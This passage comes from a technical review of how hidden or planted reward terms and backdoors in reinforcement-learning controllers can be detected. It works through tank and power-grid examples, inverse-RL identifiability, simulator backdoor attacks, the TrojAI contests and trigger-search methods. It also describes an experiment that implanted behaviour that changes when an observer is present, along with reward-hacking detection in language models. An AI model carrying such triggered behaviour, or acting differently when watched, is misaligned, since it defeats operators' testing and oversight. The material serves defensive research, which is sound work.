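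Another option is to limit the size of added terms, and the review lists reward bounds among the properties that reviewers can audit. But the limit would have to be tiny to protect weak preferences. By Zhang and colleagues' lower threshold, it would have to be 0.00225 per step to guarantee that no added terms of any kind could change what the tank controller does in a high tank. Terms that small would hardly help the controller learn.

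The review concludes that foundation models should propose what matters in a task, while trusted code should define how to calculate it and which operations are allowed. This seems right for plants where errors are expensive, but the review presents it as a research direction, not something teams have tested in practice. It also warns that a restricted language can be so small that the model only rearranges terms written by people, or so general that it is as hard to verify as ordinary code.

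### Training that assumes the reward may be altered

A learner could in principle protect itself by not fully trusting the reward it receives. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed such a method for the kind of attacker that Rakhsha and colleagues studied, who makes the smallest change to the reward that puts a chosen policy ahead of all others by a margin ε. Banihashem and colleagues measure the size of the change by the sum of squares.

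Because an attack like this changes the rewards no more than necessary, it leaves some alternatives exactly ε behind the attacker's chosen policy. The learner sees only the altered rewards, but it can use these gaps to work out which original rewards the attacker could have started from. It then picks the policy whose worst result across those possibilities is best. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy scores at least as well under the true reward as under the altered one. In a four-state example, the defensive policy avoided most of the damage, scoring 0.03 under the true reward, compared with −0.42 for the attacker's policy and 0.34 for the best possible policy.

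The method would not help much with a hidden term in a reward file. It works only if the change is the smallest one that achieves the attacker's aim, which isn't the case for a forgotten debugging bonus or a sign error. Someone who plants a term has no particular reason to minimise the sum of squares either. The proofs also need a finite list of states, known transition probabilities, and a system in which every policy visits every state. Even the tank fails this last requirement, because a normal tank never becomes high. A plant with many naturally close decisions could also look tampered with, and the learner would then give up some performance to defend against an attack that never happened.

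### When the reward code is clean

These checks cover only the reward, and a controller can learn harmful behaviour from a reward that passes all of them. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* shows this with an attack in which the simulator marks some of the controller's observations and changes its response to some of the controller's actions.

On three simulated robot tasks, policies trained in the altered simulator took the attacker's action 92% to 99% of the time when the trigger was present. Their ordinary returns were between 6% below and 11% above those of normally trained policies, about the size of the variation between training runs. Two older attacks that could change the rewards reached at most 66% on the same tasks. On four Atari games, the success rate was 98% to 100%. The researchers also moved two policies from the simulator to real robots. One was supposed to cross an intersection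 without hitting another robot, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger appeared.

The paper proves that, under a mild assumption about the task, the best policy in the altered simulator is also the best policy for the real task when the trigger is absent. A controller that has learned the backdoor perfectly will therefore pass any test that doesn't include the trigger. In the three simulated robot tasks, the trigger was an artificial flag in the controller's input, so someone would have to produce the equivalent in a real plant. The physical robots' triggers were objects that their depth cameras could see.

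According to the paper, no existing defence applies directly. The changes to the simulator are hard to spot during training because they resemble *domain randomisation*, in which teams vary the simulator to make a controller more robust. Methods that compare suspicious inputs with clean data don't work either, because all the data comes from the altered simulator. As an immediate precaution, the paper recommends using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the team can read, but warns that reading the code may not catch every problem.

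## What a policy reveals about its reward in theory

Checking reward code requires the code, but an operator often receives only the trained policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward from a policy or from records of its behaviour. In 1964, before the problem had this name, Kalman asked whether one could determine the coefficients of an optimal controller's cost function by watching the controller, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

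A reward is *identifiable* if the available data determine it uniquely, or up to a stated class of equivalent rewards. Behaviour alone leaves a class that includes rewards both with and without a hidden term. Extra information can shrink that class, and the vendor may already have some of it.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Suppose an inspector finds that a tank controller always leaves a high tank high. If the reward has a penalty p for a high tank and a bonus b for waiting in one, waiting is the best action whenever b is more than 0.9p. The finding therefore fits the hidden term from earlier, with p = 0.05 and b = 0.06, but it fits p = 1 and b = 0.95 equally well. It also fits p = −0.05 and b = 0, a reward with no hidden term that suits someone who wants the tank full.

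A constant reward also fits any policy. If every step gives a reward of 1 regardless of the action, all policies earn the same return, so all are optimal. Cao and colleagues describe another reward that fits any given deterministic policy. It gives any positive amount for the action the policy takes in each state and zero for every other action.

If two rewards lead to the same policy, the records have the same distribution under both, so no method that uses only the records can tell the rewards apart, however much data it has. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this limit to the problem itself rather than to any particular method.

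Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards many kinds of data leave open, assuming unlimited data. For an optimal policy that uses every optimal action, including ties, a second reward R₂ fits equally well if there is some function Ψ such that, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

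with equality exactly for the actions that the policy takes. Ψ is a new value function, and anyone may choose it freely. The rewards for the policy's own actions must then add up to Ψ, while the other actions may fall short by any amount.

For the controller that waits, suppose Ψ(normal) = 10 and Ψ(high) = 20. The reward for waiting must then be 20 − 0.9 · 20 = 2, and the reward for draining can be anything below 20 − 0.9 · 10 = 11. Waiting would still be the best action if the immediate reward for draining were 10, five times the reward for waiting.

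### What a randomised policy adds

A policy that chooses at random, with better actions more likely, carries more information because its probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Researchers mostly use two models of such a policy. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy follows

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/T)

where Q is the optimal action value and the *temperature* T sets how random the choices are. A *maximum-entropy* policy has the same form, but its Q also includes a bonus at every future step for keeping its choices varied. The first model describes a controller that makes slips it did not plan for, and the second a controller that allows for its own randomness.

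Skalse and colleagues proved that both kinds of policy are consistent with the same class of rewards, which can differ from one another in only two ways. One is potential-based shaping, which leaves every action gap unchanged. The other is moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same. For example, if a drain valve works half the time, a reward of 0.95 for trying it has the same effect as a reward of 1.95 when it works and −0.05 when it sticks.

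For the honest tank with T = 0.05, the action gap of 0.045 gives odds of exp(0.045/0.05), or about 2.46 to 1, in favour of draining a high tank. A bonus of 0.02 for waiting is below the threshold of 0.045, so draining is still the best action and an optimal policy would look the same as before. But the bonus reduces the gap to 0.025 and the odds to exp(0.5), or about 1.65 to 1, so the controller drains on 62% of its decisions in a high tank instead of 71%.

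An inspector who can run the network on a high tank can read these probabilities directly. Without that access, the inspector would need to watch the controller make roughly 200 decisions in a high tank to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The inspector still can't tell from the odds whether someone added a bonus or weakened the penalty. A penalty of 0.0278 with no bonus also gives a gap of 0.025, so it produces the same odds of 1.65 to 1. The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping, with Φ(high) = −0.022. The inspector can conclude, however, that the approved reward, with p = 0.05 and no bonus, doesn't match the policy.

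This works only if the policy's action probabilities follow a Boltzmann formula with a known temperature. PPO produces probabilities, but nothing in the algorithm forces them to match such a formula. Operators may also run a randomised policy by always taking its most likely action. The logs then lack the extra information in the probabilities, though the network still contains it.

### Logs contain less than the policy

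A log covers only the states the controller visited. If every run starts with a normal tank, the log contains nothing about p or b. Skalse and colleagues found that the reward in unvisited states can take almost any value that is not high enough to attract the policy there.

The tank with an extra fill action illustrates this exception. If the controller never fills a normal tank, a high tank can't be worth more than 10 to it, so with p = 0.05 the bonus can't exceed 0.05. A bonus between 0.045 and 0.05 would still make the controller wait when the tank is high, but that waiting would not appear in any log of normal operation.

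The table compares the kinds of evidence, assuming the inspector knows the discount, the temperature and how the tank behaves. The last row is relevant to the value networks discussed below.

| Evidence | Rewards that it can't separate | Possible values of p and b in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that start with a normal tank | Almost any reward in unvisited states | All values |
| An optimal policy that waits in a high tank | All rewards under which waiting is best | All with b > 0.9p |
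| Boltzmann policy with odds of 1.65 to 1 for draining | Rewards with the same action gaps | All with 0.9p − b = 0.025 |
| Exact action values Q | Rewards with the same average for each state and action | One pair |

### Narrowing the candidates

Cao and colleagues gave a simple count of what is missing for a maximum-entropy policy. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. They proved that these are exactly the values of the states. For any function v that someone cares to choose, there is one reward that gives the observed policy and has v as its value function:

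r(s, a) = T · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Approvers can remove this freedom if they know the reward for one action in each state. Suppose they know that the reward is 1 for a normal step and 0.95 for draining a high tank. For the Boltzmann tank controller with odds of 1.65 to 1 in favor of draining, the value of draining is then 9.95 and the value of waiting is 9.95 − 0.025 = 9.925. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state, 0.9 · 9.95, gives a reward of 0.97 for waiting, which is 0.02 more than the approved reward.

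**Several discounts or environments.** Cao and colleagues also proved that two maximum-entropy policies can identify the reward up to a constant if they come from the same reward but from different discounts or sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same function as shaping it with another potential in the second, the two policies can't distinguish that function from the true reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers two and three environments, as well as a single environment in which only the discount varies.

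The same idea applies to the Boltzmann tank. The table gives the odds in favour of draining for the two rewards that looked identical at a discount of 0.9.

| Training setup | Bonus of 0.02, penalty of 0.05 | No bonus, penalty of 0.0278 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Discount 0.99 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| Discount 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| Discount 0.9, draining works half the time | 1.52 | 1.58 |

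In principle any of the last three rows is enough. But separating 1.80 from 1.73 by observation takes about 21,000 decisions in a high tank, whereas separating 1.11 from 1.32 takes about 1,000. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the equations may have a unique solution and still be so sensitive that small errors in the estimated policy or transitions make the answer badly wrong.

Someone has to train the second policy on the same reward code, and a team with that code could read it instead. The method is therefore most useful to an operator whose vendor won't disclose the reward but will retrain on request. The operator then has to trust that the vendor used the same code both times.

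A controller that takes account of a known end time can reveal more about its reward, because the future matters less as the end approaches, and on the last step only the immediate reward counts. The honest tank gives the same reward for draining and waiting, so on that step a Boltzmann policy picks each half the time. With the 0.02 bonus, it favors waiting at odds of exp(0.4), or 1.49 to 1, whatever the penalty is. Cao and colleagues give the general conditions for this, which are that the controller can reach every state and that its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

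**Rewards that depend only on the state.** Many methods assume that the reward ignores the action. Cao and colleagues proved that such a reward is identifiable up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and every state is linked to every other through shared predecessors. This tightened an earlier condition from Fu and colleagues (2018). The tank meets these conditions, since a high tank can lead to either state.

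Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is risky when looking for hidden terms. For the controller with the bonus of 0.02, this assumption gives a penalty of 0.0278 and no bonus. That answer is precise but wrong, because the bonus depends on the action. In a plant with more actions, there may be no state-only reward that fits the policy. Such a failure would show that the reward depends on the action or that the model of the learner is wrong.

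Researchers have not found a general way around the ambiguity. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a paper on inferring other players' aims, responds by observing the other player in several environments and settling for less than the exact reward.

### Reading the reward from a value network

The action values contain much more. Rearranging the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

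so anyone with the exact Q, the discount and the transition probabilities can calculate the average reward for every state and action. Skalse and colleagues proved that only the division of that reward between possible next states stays hidden. A deployed DQN controller still contains its Q-values.

For the controller trained with the 0.06 bonus, Q is 10 in the normal state. When the tank is high, Q is 9.95 for draining and 10.1 for waiting, so the value of that state is 10.1, the larger of the two.

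r(high, drain) = 9.95 − 0.9 · 10 = 0.95

r(high, wait) = 10.1 − 0.9 · 10.1 = 1.01

The approved reward for waiting is 0.95, so the difference of 0.06 is the hidden term.

PPO's value network gives only V. If someone kept it after training, the inspector can still use it to calculate the average reward for the actions the policy takes, which for a controller that always waits is 10.1 − 0.9 · 10.1 = 1.01. This average includes a bonus that succeeded in shaping the policy's behavior, since the policy now collects it. It would not include a penalty of 0.5 for draining, because a controller that has learned to wait never drains.

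In practice, it is hard to get the values accurately enough. If each value can be wrong by e, the calculated reward can be wrong by up to 1.9e at a discount of 0.9. A term of 0.06 is sure to be detectable only if the errors stay below about 0.03, or 0.3% of a value near 10. At a discount of 0.99, the values are ten times larger, so detecting the same term requires an accuracy of about 0.03%. An error that is the same in every state matters less, since most of it cancels in the subtraction.

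The values are also unreliable in states that training rarely reached. If the pipeline clipped or rescaled rewards, the result reflects the altered rewards. The inspector needs the simulator to compute E[V(s′)] and the training settings for the rest of the calculation.

### When the inspector's model of the learner is wrong

All these results assume that the inspector knows how the learner turns a reward into a policy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in that assumption are harmless. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

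| Inspector's model | Errors that do no harm |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | None, under either standard |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Under the stricter standard, a wrong temperature only. Under the weaker one, any policy that tries every action and gives the best actions the highest probability |
| Maximum-entropy policy | Under the stricter standard, a wrong weight on the entropy bonus only |

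An error that preserves the ranking of policies can still mislead someone looking for a hidden term. Suppose the inspector sees odds of 1.65 to 1 and believes that T is 0.1 when it is 0.05. The inspector then calculates a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.025. This is slightly larger than the honest gap of 0.045, so the bonus of 0.02 goes unnoticed. The inspector would find the scale error by comparing several decisions whose gaps the team trusts.

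Confusing the two kinds of randomised policy produces the opposite mistake. With the honest reward and T = 0.05, a maximum-entropy controller drains a high tank about 3.7 times as often as it waits, partly because a normal tank lets it vary its actions freely. An inspector who assumes a Boltzmann policy would calculate a gap of 0.065 and report a 0.02 penalty for waiting that is not in the reward code.

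None of the models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a controller trained with a discount of 0.9 always drains, and the inspector assumes 0.91. A reward of 1 for a normal step, −4.05 for draining and 0.5 for waiting would explain this behaviour, because at 0.91 draining is worth 6.06 and waiting forever 5.56. At the real discount of 0.9, draining is worth 4.95 and waiting forever 5.0, so a controller trained on the inferred reward would wait instead of draining.

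The 2023 paper suggested that small errors in the discount would do little damage, and left the question for later work. However, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards and concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

These papers are mainly about inferring what people want, and people are harder to model than trained controllers. A vendor can usually look up the algorithm and the discount, so keeping the training settings matters almost as much as keeping the reward. Without those settings, it can be difficult to tell afterwards which discount produced a given policy, according to the 2023 paper.

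Even with records of the settings, it can be unclear whether the learner failed. A controller that leaves a tank's level high could be an excellent learner with a hidden bonus, or a poor one without the bonus that never learned to drain the tank. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a relevant result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018). If a method infers both the reward and the learner's way of pursuing it from one set of behaviour, and prefers the simplest joint explanation, degenerate solutions are always available.

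### Checking the policy against the approved reward

An approver usually doesn't need to recover the reward. The easier question is whether the policy is close to the best one for the reward that the approvers signed off. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, measure this by the return that the policy gives up under a stated reward r:

loss = J*(r) − J(π, r)

Here J is the average return from the starting states, and J* is the highest average any policy can achieve. A loss of zero means the policy is optimal for r.

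This question also takes much less data to answer. Lazzati and colleagues proved that learning the full set of rewards that fit a policy can require observing the policy in every state, even when the reward and the transitions are linear in known features. Their method for testing stated rewards avoids this, because in linear tasks the number of simulated runs it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

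Averaging the loss over starting states can obscure the effect of a hidden term. If every run starts with a normal tank, the controller that waits has an average loss of zero. If one run in 100 starts in the high state, the average loss is 0.0045, although the loss from that state is 0.45. Approvers therefore need the loss in every state rather than the average.

A standard test from dynamic programming provides this. It calculates the advantage of every action over the trained policy, with V taken for that policy under the approved reward:

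advantage(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

If no action has a positive advantage in any state, the policy is optimal everywhere. If no advantage exceeds δ, the policy is within δ/(1 − γ) of optimal in every state. For the controller that waits, draining a high tank has an advantage of 0.45, so someone who doesn't know about the bonus can still detect the problem.

The test needs the approved reward as working code, the discount, and a simulator that can start in any chosen state. It doesn't need the hidden reward, the value network or a model of the learner. A large plant still requires a lot of simulation. With 273 actions, as in the 14-substation grid task, checking 10,000 states takes about 2.7 million simulated runs, or 273 million steps at 100 steps a run. Random events in the simulator would multiply that total. The states checked must also include the trigger states, and there is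 no formula for finding them.

Every trained network falls somewhat short of optimal, so a positive advantage doesn't prove that there is a hidden term. Approvers therefore have to tolerate small advantages, but the tolerance must be smaller than the gaps of the decisions they care about. A team that accepted a loss of 5% of the return would pass the controller that waits forever, because it loses 0.45 out of 9.95.

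The test also can't find a term that decides between actions the approved reward values equally. If p were 0, draining and waiting would earn the same return, and a bonus of any size would make the controller wait. The controller's loss under the approved reward would be zero in every state.

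## Testing trained policies for conditional behaviour

Anyone with a trained controller can test it in a simulator, but the test reveals the effect of a hidden term only if it reaches the trigger states. A simple formula shows how easily a long test can miss them.

### How long a test has to be

Suppose the trigger states make up a fraction f of the steps in a test, and the steps are independent. The chance that n steps all miss them is

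(1 − f)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs on a fraction f = 1/100,000 of steps, a test of 100,000 steps contains one trigger step on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 95% chance of seeing the trigger takes about 3/f steps, or 300,000 here. At the grid simulator's five minutes per step, that is nearly three years of operation.

Steps in a real test aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. A tank that is high now will probably still be high a minute later, so trigger steps come in clusters. If each visit to the trigger states lasts 100 steps, the same share of trigger steps means only one visit per 10 million steps. A test of 100,000 steps then has about a 99% chance of missing every visit. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 30 million steps, or about 285 years of grid operation.

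Some tests can't succeed at any length, such as runs of the simplest tank that all begin in the normal state.

A tester can do much better by choosing the starting states. If runs begin at random levels between empty and full, one run in ten begins above 90%, and 29 runs give a 95% chance of at least one such start. But the tester has to know that the level matters, and random starts rarely produce a trigger that needs several readings at once, just as random scans of the reward code rarely find one.

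A test that reaches the trigger state can still miss the conditional behaviour if it doesn't score what the policy does there. Waiting for one step in a high tank and then draining it lowers the return under the approved reward by 0.045, which nobody would notice in a return of about 10.

### TrojAI's reinforcement-learning agents

A detector that analyses a network's weights doesn't have to reach the trigger states. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, tested this idea in a series of contests, some using agents trained by reinforcement learning. Reese and colleagues describe four tasks in which the organisers trained some agents normally and gave others a backdoor, which the programme calls a *trojan*.

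| Task | Trigger | Effect of the altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld: cross a grid without entering lava | Shifted values in the agent's observation | Pays for entering lava |
| Randomized LavaWorld: the same, with lava placed at random | Five lava squares in the shape of a cross | Pays for entering one of those five squares |
| Colorful Memory: remember an object and choose the matching one later | A pattern of wall colours | Favours the wrong object |
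| Safety Gymnasium: drive a wheeled robot to a target | Other moving objects that flank or follow the robot | Favours hitting an obstacle |

The lava cross and the wall colours can appear by chance in an ordinary run, so they resemble a plant state much more than an image patch does. Reese and colleagues write that changing the reward alone is often enough to train such an agent. But the organisers of Randomized LavaWorld could also generate runs that always contained the cross, so that the agent learned the behaviour in a reasonable time. Someone who can edit only a reward file has no such control over how often the trigger occurs.

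The team also tried to train an agent to behave well while an observer was present and differently otherwise, using a reward that made this worthwhile. Ordinary training never produced the change in behaviour, but the team could easily implant it by altering the training data or training the agent to imitate examples. An incentive in the reward can therefore fail to shape a policy, as the tank learner's slow progress towards waiting also suggests.

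Contestants received example agents labelled as clean or trojaned, 238 for LavaWorld and 222 for Randomized LavaWorld. Their detectors then had to give the probability that each of a set of hidden agents had a trojan. The main score in later rounds was *ROC-AUC*, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

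Simple methods did well. One detector calculated statistics of the weights, such as their average, spread and extremes, and passed them to a standard classifier. It scored 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.95 on Randomized LavaWorld, and processed all the agents in either round in less than 17 minutes. A second method looked for a weighted sum of the weights that separated the two groups. Depending on its settings, it scored 0.99 to 1.00 on LavaWorld but only 0.81 to 0.89 on Randomized LavaWorld.

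Reese and colleagues' averages for the three later rounds include only the detectors that met a minimum standard, so the typical submission probably did worse than those averages.

| Round | Agents | Detectors included | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These scores are good, but they would be less useful to an approver than to a contestant. Suppose one controller in 1,000 has a hidden term, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Of every 1,000 controllers, it would flag about 101, and on average fewer than one of those would have a hidden term. A flag could still be a good reason to test a controller more thoroughly.

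### Agents unlike the examples

The detectors were less accurate on successful agents, which are the ones an approver is most likely to see. In Colorful Memory, they correctly classified 85% of agents with an average reward of at least 0.915 on clean runs, compared with 95% of less successful agents. In Safety Gymnasium, their accuracy fell from 94% to 84% for agents that succeeded in at least 98.5% of runs in one of the test environments. Deeper and narrower networks were also harder to classify.

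Averages can hide a complete failure on one agent. The counts for Colorful Memory imply that one trigger pattern appeared in a single agent, and only 5 of the 17 detectors classified that agent correctly.

Reese and colleagues tested some detectors on models from rounds the detectors hadn't been designed for. The test covered three rounds of image classifiers and no agents. Some detectors did well in their own round and poorly in the other two, although one team's later versions carried over better. Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors easily overfit to the examples or to the details of a round, and are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A detector built from LavaWorld agents is therefore unlikely to work on a grid controller without new examples.

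A team could make those examples by training many controllers on its own simulator, with and without toy hidden terms. That could take hundreds of training runs, although some later contests gave contestants only one clean model and one trojaned model. The toy terms would also have to resemble the real one. TrojAI's altered rewards trained agents to do roughly the opposite of their task, and the effect of a small bonus for waiting in a high tank may be harder to detect in the weights.

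Weak backdoors can be harder to find. Reese and colleagues took detectors that had ranked a set of language models perfectly and ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Some still did well, but the worst did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the median loss was less than 0.05. An accidental hidden term may produce similarly unreliable behaviour, because nobody has tuned it to work every time.

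The weight-based methods worked best on small networks, which is encouraging for control. But the report also found that a network much larger than its task requires, such as a standard large network used for a simple plant, has more room for a backdoor.

### Searching a simulator for the trigger

Another approach is to search for situations in which the policy does badly. *BackdooRL*, an earlier attack, trained agents for two-player games to lose once the opponent made a particular sequence of moves. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) looks for such sequences by training a second agent as the opponent and rewarding it when the suspect agent does badly, so it learns moves that set off the backdoor.

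Within 2,000 training iterations, the method found moves that acted as a trigger in at least 11.6% of attempts against four-legged "ant" agents and 36.6% against humanoid agents. It found none in agents without a backdoor. If attempts are independent, a tester would need about 25 for a 95% chance of finding a trigger in the ant, and seven in the humanoid. To repair an agent, the method trains it further against these moves. This significantly raised the agents' win rate.

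Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replaced the second agent with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a planning method that builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a state in the simulator and choose an opponent's move, either at random or close to the move that has done the most damage so far.
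2. Let the suspect policy respond, and continue the simulation for a number of steps.
3. Score the move by the reward the policy lost, and pass that score back up the tree.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then replay the worst sequences to confirm that they reliably cause the failure.

The method needs only a simulator and the policy's actions, not its weights. In the humanoid game, it detected the backdoor in over 99% of cases. In a simulated mobile phone network with a backdoor that was hard to set off, its detection rate was more than 61.4 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

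Chen and colleagues also use the results to protect a policy while it runs. When the opponent's move is close to a known trigger, a short search replaces the policy's choice with the action that has the best simulated return. This raised the humanoid's win rate from 35% to 53% without retraining. But the search has to look far enough ahead. When the tank level is high, draining and waiting both earn 0.95 on the first step under the approved reward, so a planner that looked only one step ahead would not favour draining.

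Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can't cover every sequence and may miss rare triggers. They recommend repeating it with different random seeds.

### Artificial triggers and plant states

Many other defences assume an artificial mark on the input. Some try to reconstruct an image patch and then retrain the policy to ignore it. Others remove the parts of an observation that don't occur in clean data. Neither approach would help when the trigger is a high tank level, because the reading is genuine. The published results for these defences may also be hard to repeat. Chen and colleagues couldn't match the reported performance of one of them, SHINE, even with its official code and advice from its first author.

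A 2024 method by Vyas and colleagues is meant for triggers within the normal range of observations. It looks for unusual activity in the network's neurons and requires access to the network and a set of clean data. For a plant, the difficulty would be choosing the clean data. If they include high tank levels, the method may treat the planted behaviour as normal, and if they don't, it may flag every high level, including those that a good controller handles correctly.

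| Method | What the tester needs | Could it find an ordinary plant state? |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI weight detectors | The weights and labelled example policies | It can flag the policy, but doesn't identify the state |
| *PolicyCleanse* | A simulator, and the weights for repair | Yes, if disturbances take the opponent's place |
| Chen and colleagues | A simulator and the policy's actions | Yes, if disturbances take the opponent's place |
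| Patch reconstruction | Usually the weights | No |
| Neuron activity (Vyas and colleagues) | The weights and clean data | Possibly, depending on the clean data |

A plant has no opponent, but a tester could let the search choose disturbances such as rainfall, demand or the loss of a power line. The game results don't cover this use. Unlike an opponent, which can make its moves in any order, a tester has to keep the disturbances physically possible.

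### Inferring what a language model learned to pursue

Researchers have also tried to infer the reward from the trained model. Some of this work uses language models trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a separate reward model, built from people's judgements, scores each response. The training reward is therefore a neural network, and working out what the language model learned from it is much like the problem an approver faces with a controller.

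In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic responses from each trained model above toxic ones from the original model by as wide a margin as possible.

In a toy version with sentences that described someone or something with a pleasant or an insulting adjective, the inferred reward identified 90% of the non-toxic sentences, and 75% of the sentences it classed as non-toxic were non-toxic. Its ranking was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.40, which means that it put about 70% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. In the main experiment, the inferred rewards classified text as toxic or not with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, although the abstract gives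 a maximum of 85%.

These figures show that the method recovered the known aim, but not that it could find an unknown one. The researchers selected the examples by toxicity, so the inferred reward had to be about toxicity. If the training reward had also favoured praise for a certain product, this comparison might never have shown it. The inferred rewards were also slightly more accurate than the training reward. That is welcome in a toxicity filter, but it means that they didn't reproduce the training reward's mistakes, which are what an approver looking for a hidden term wants to find.

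Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare the trained model with its earlier version more directly. They assume that training makes a response more likely when its reward is higher, so that the reward of a response is

R = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the earlier model) + constant

with a separate constant for each prompt. They train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that otherwise comes from the earlier model, and its scores then serve as the inferred reward. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activity down into many features of which only a few are active at once, splits each score into parts that a person can try to interpret.

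The inferred rewards correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher. Models trained on the inferred rewards won about half of their comparisons with the original trained models, as expected if the two behave alike. Given some examples of reward hacking, the method identified the features responsible and used them to detect hacked responses with over 90% precision.

### What may not carry over to a controller

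Comparing two versions transfers well to control if the plant has an earlier controller that people trust. For example, the randomised tank controllers from the discussion of identifiable rewards have a temperature of 0.05. The honest one favours draining a high tank by odds of 2.46 to 1, and the one with a bonus of 0.02 favours it by 1.65 to 1. The logarithm of the ratio of these odds is 0.4, and multiplying it by the temperature gives 0.02, the size of the bonus.

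The comparison is much less useful without a trusted earlier controller. Teams often train a controller from random starting weights, and comparing it with a random policy would show everything it had learned, both useful and harmful. A controller that always takes its best action also has no odds to compare.

Beigi and colleagues also need examples of the bad behaviour, which they had because they studied known problems such as overlong answers and needless refusals. An approver who suspects a hidden term has no such examples, and anyone who had them would already know the trigger. Neither Beigi and colleagues nor Joselowitz and colleagues asked investigators to find an aim without knowing anything about it.

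Reese and colleagues report similar limits on looking inside a model. Simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity could recognise when a backdoor was active, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, but they had been trained on inputs labelled as containing the trigger. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for a feature that represented a known trigger word, but couldn't show that they had found one.

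A small control network takes a limited number of measurements with known meanings as inputs, so a tester can plot its action against the tank level. This is much easier than interpreting a feature of a language model, but the plot still has to include high tank levels.

### Searching for departures from the approved reward

A tester who has the approved reward can search for states where another action would do better under that reward, rather than states where the policy does badly. The advantage described in the previous section measures how much better the other action would do.

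The choice of score matters a great deal. Suppose the simulator also includes a storm that floods the tank whatever the controller does.

| Starting state | Policy's return under the approved reward | Best possible return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| High | 9.5 | 9.95 | 0.45 |
| Storm | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A search for the largest loss would find the high tank, whereas a search for the lowest return would stop at the storm, where the policy has made no mistake. Scoring the policy with the reward code used in training would be worse still, because the hidden bonus raises the return from a high tank to 10.1 and makes it look like the best state. Chen and colleagues let the tester replace the reward with any signal of bad outcomes, so their method could use the loss.

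The search needs everything the previous section's advantage test needs. It also needs limits on what is physically possible, or it will spend time on states the plant can't reach.

One way to reduce the computation in the advantage test is to train a second controller on the approved reward, with many runs starting in unusual states, and simulate only the states where the two controllers disagree. If they disagree in 5% of a million states, two 100-step runs for each disagreement take 10 million simulated steps, compared with 27 billion for trying all 273 grid actions in every state. Many disagreements will be harmless, because two controllers trained on the approved reward often differ where the action gap is small. The comparison will also miss any mistakes the two controllers share.

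The search works best when the loss rises gradually as states get closer to the trigger, because it can follow that slope. A conditional term can remove the slope. If the controller behaves perfectly up to a level of 0.9 and waits above it, every state below 0.9 has a loss of zero, and the search has nothing to guide it until it happens to try a higher level. Neural networks tend to blur such boundaries, which would help. But when a trigger needs several conditions at once, the search may be little better than random sampling until it meets all of them.

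An approver therefore can't use the results from the two game-based methods to estimate how often such a search would succeed on a plant. In those tests, the backdoor made the agent fall or lose, causing a large, obvious drop in reward, while a hidden term may reduce reward by 0.45 out of 10. A fair trial could use the kind of Grid2Op experiment suggested earlier for coding mistakes, but give testers only the policies, the approved reward and the simulator. It should include clean controllers, to count false alarms, and record how many simulated steps each search used.
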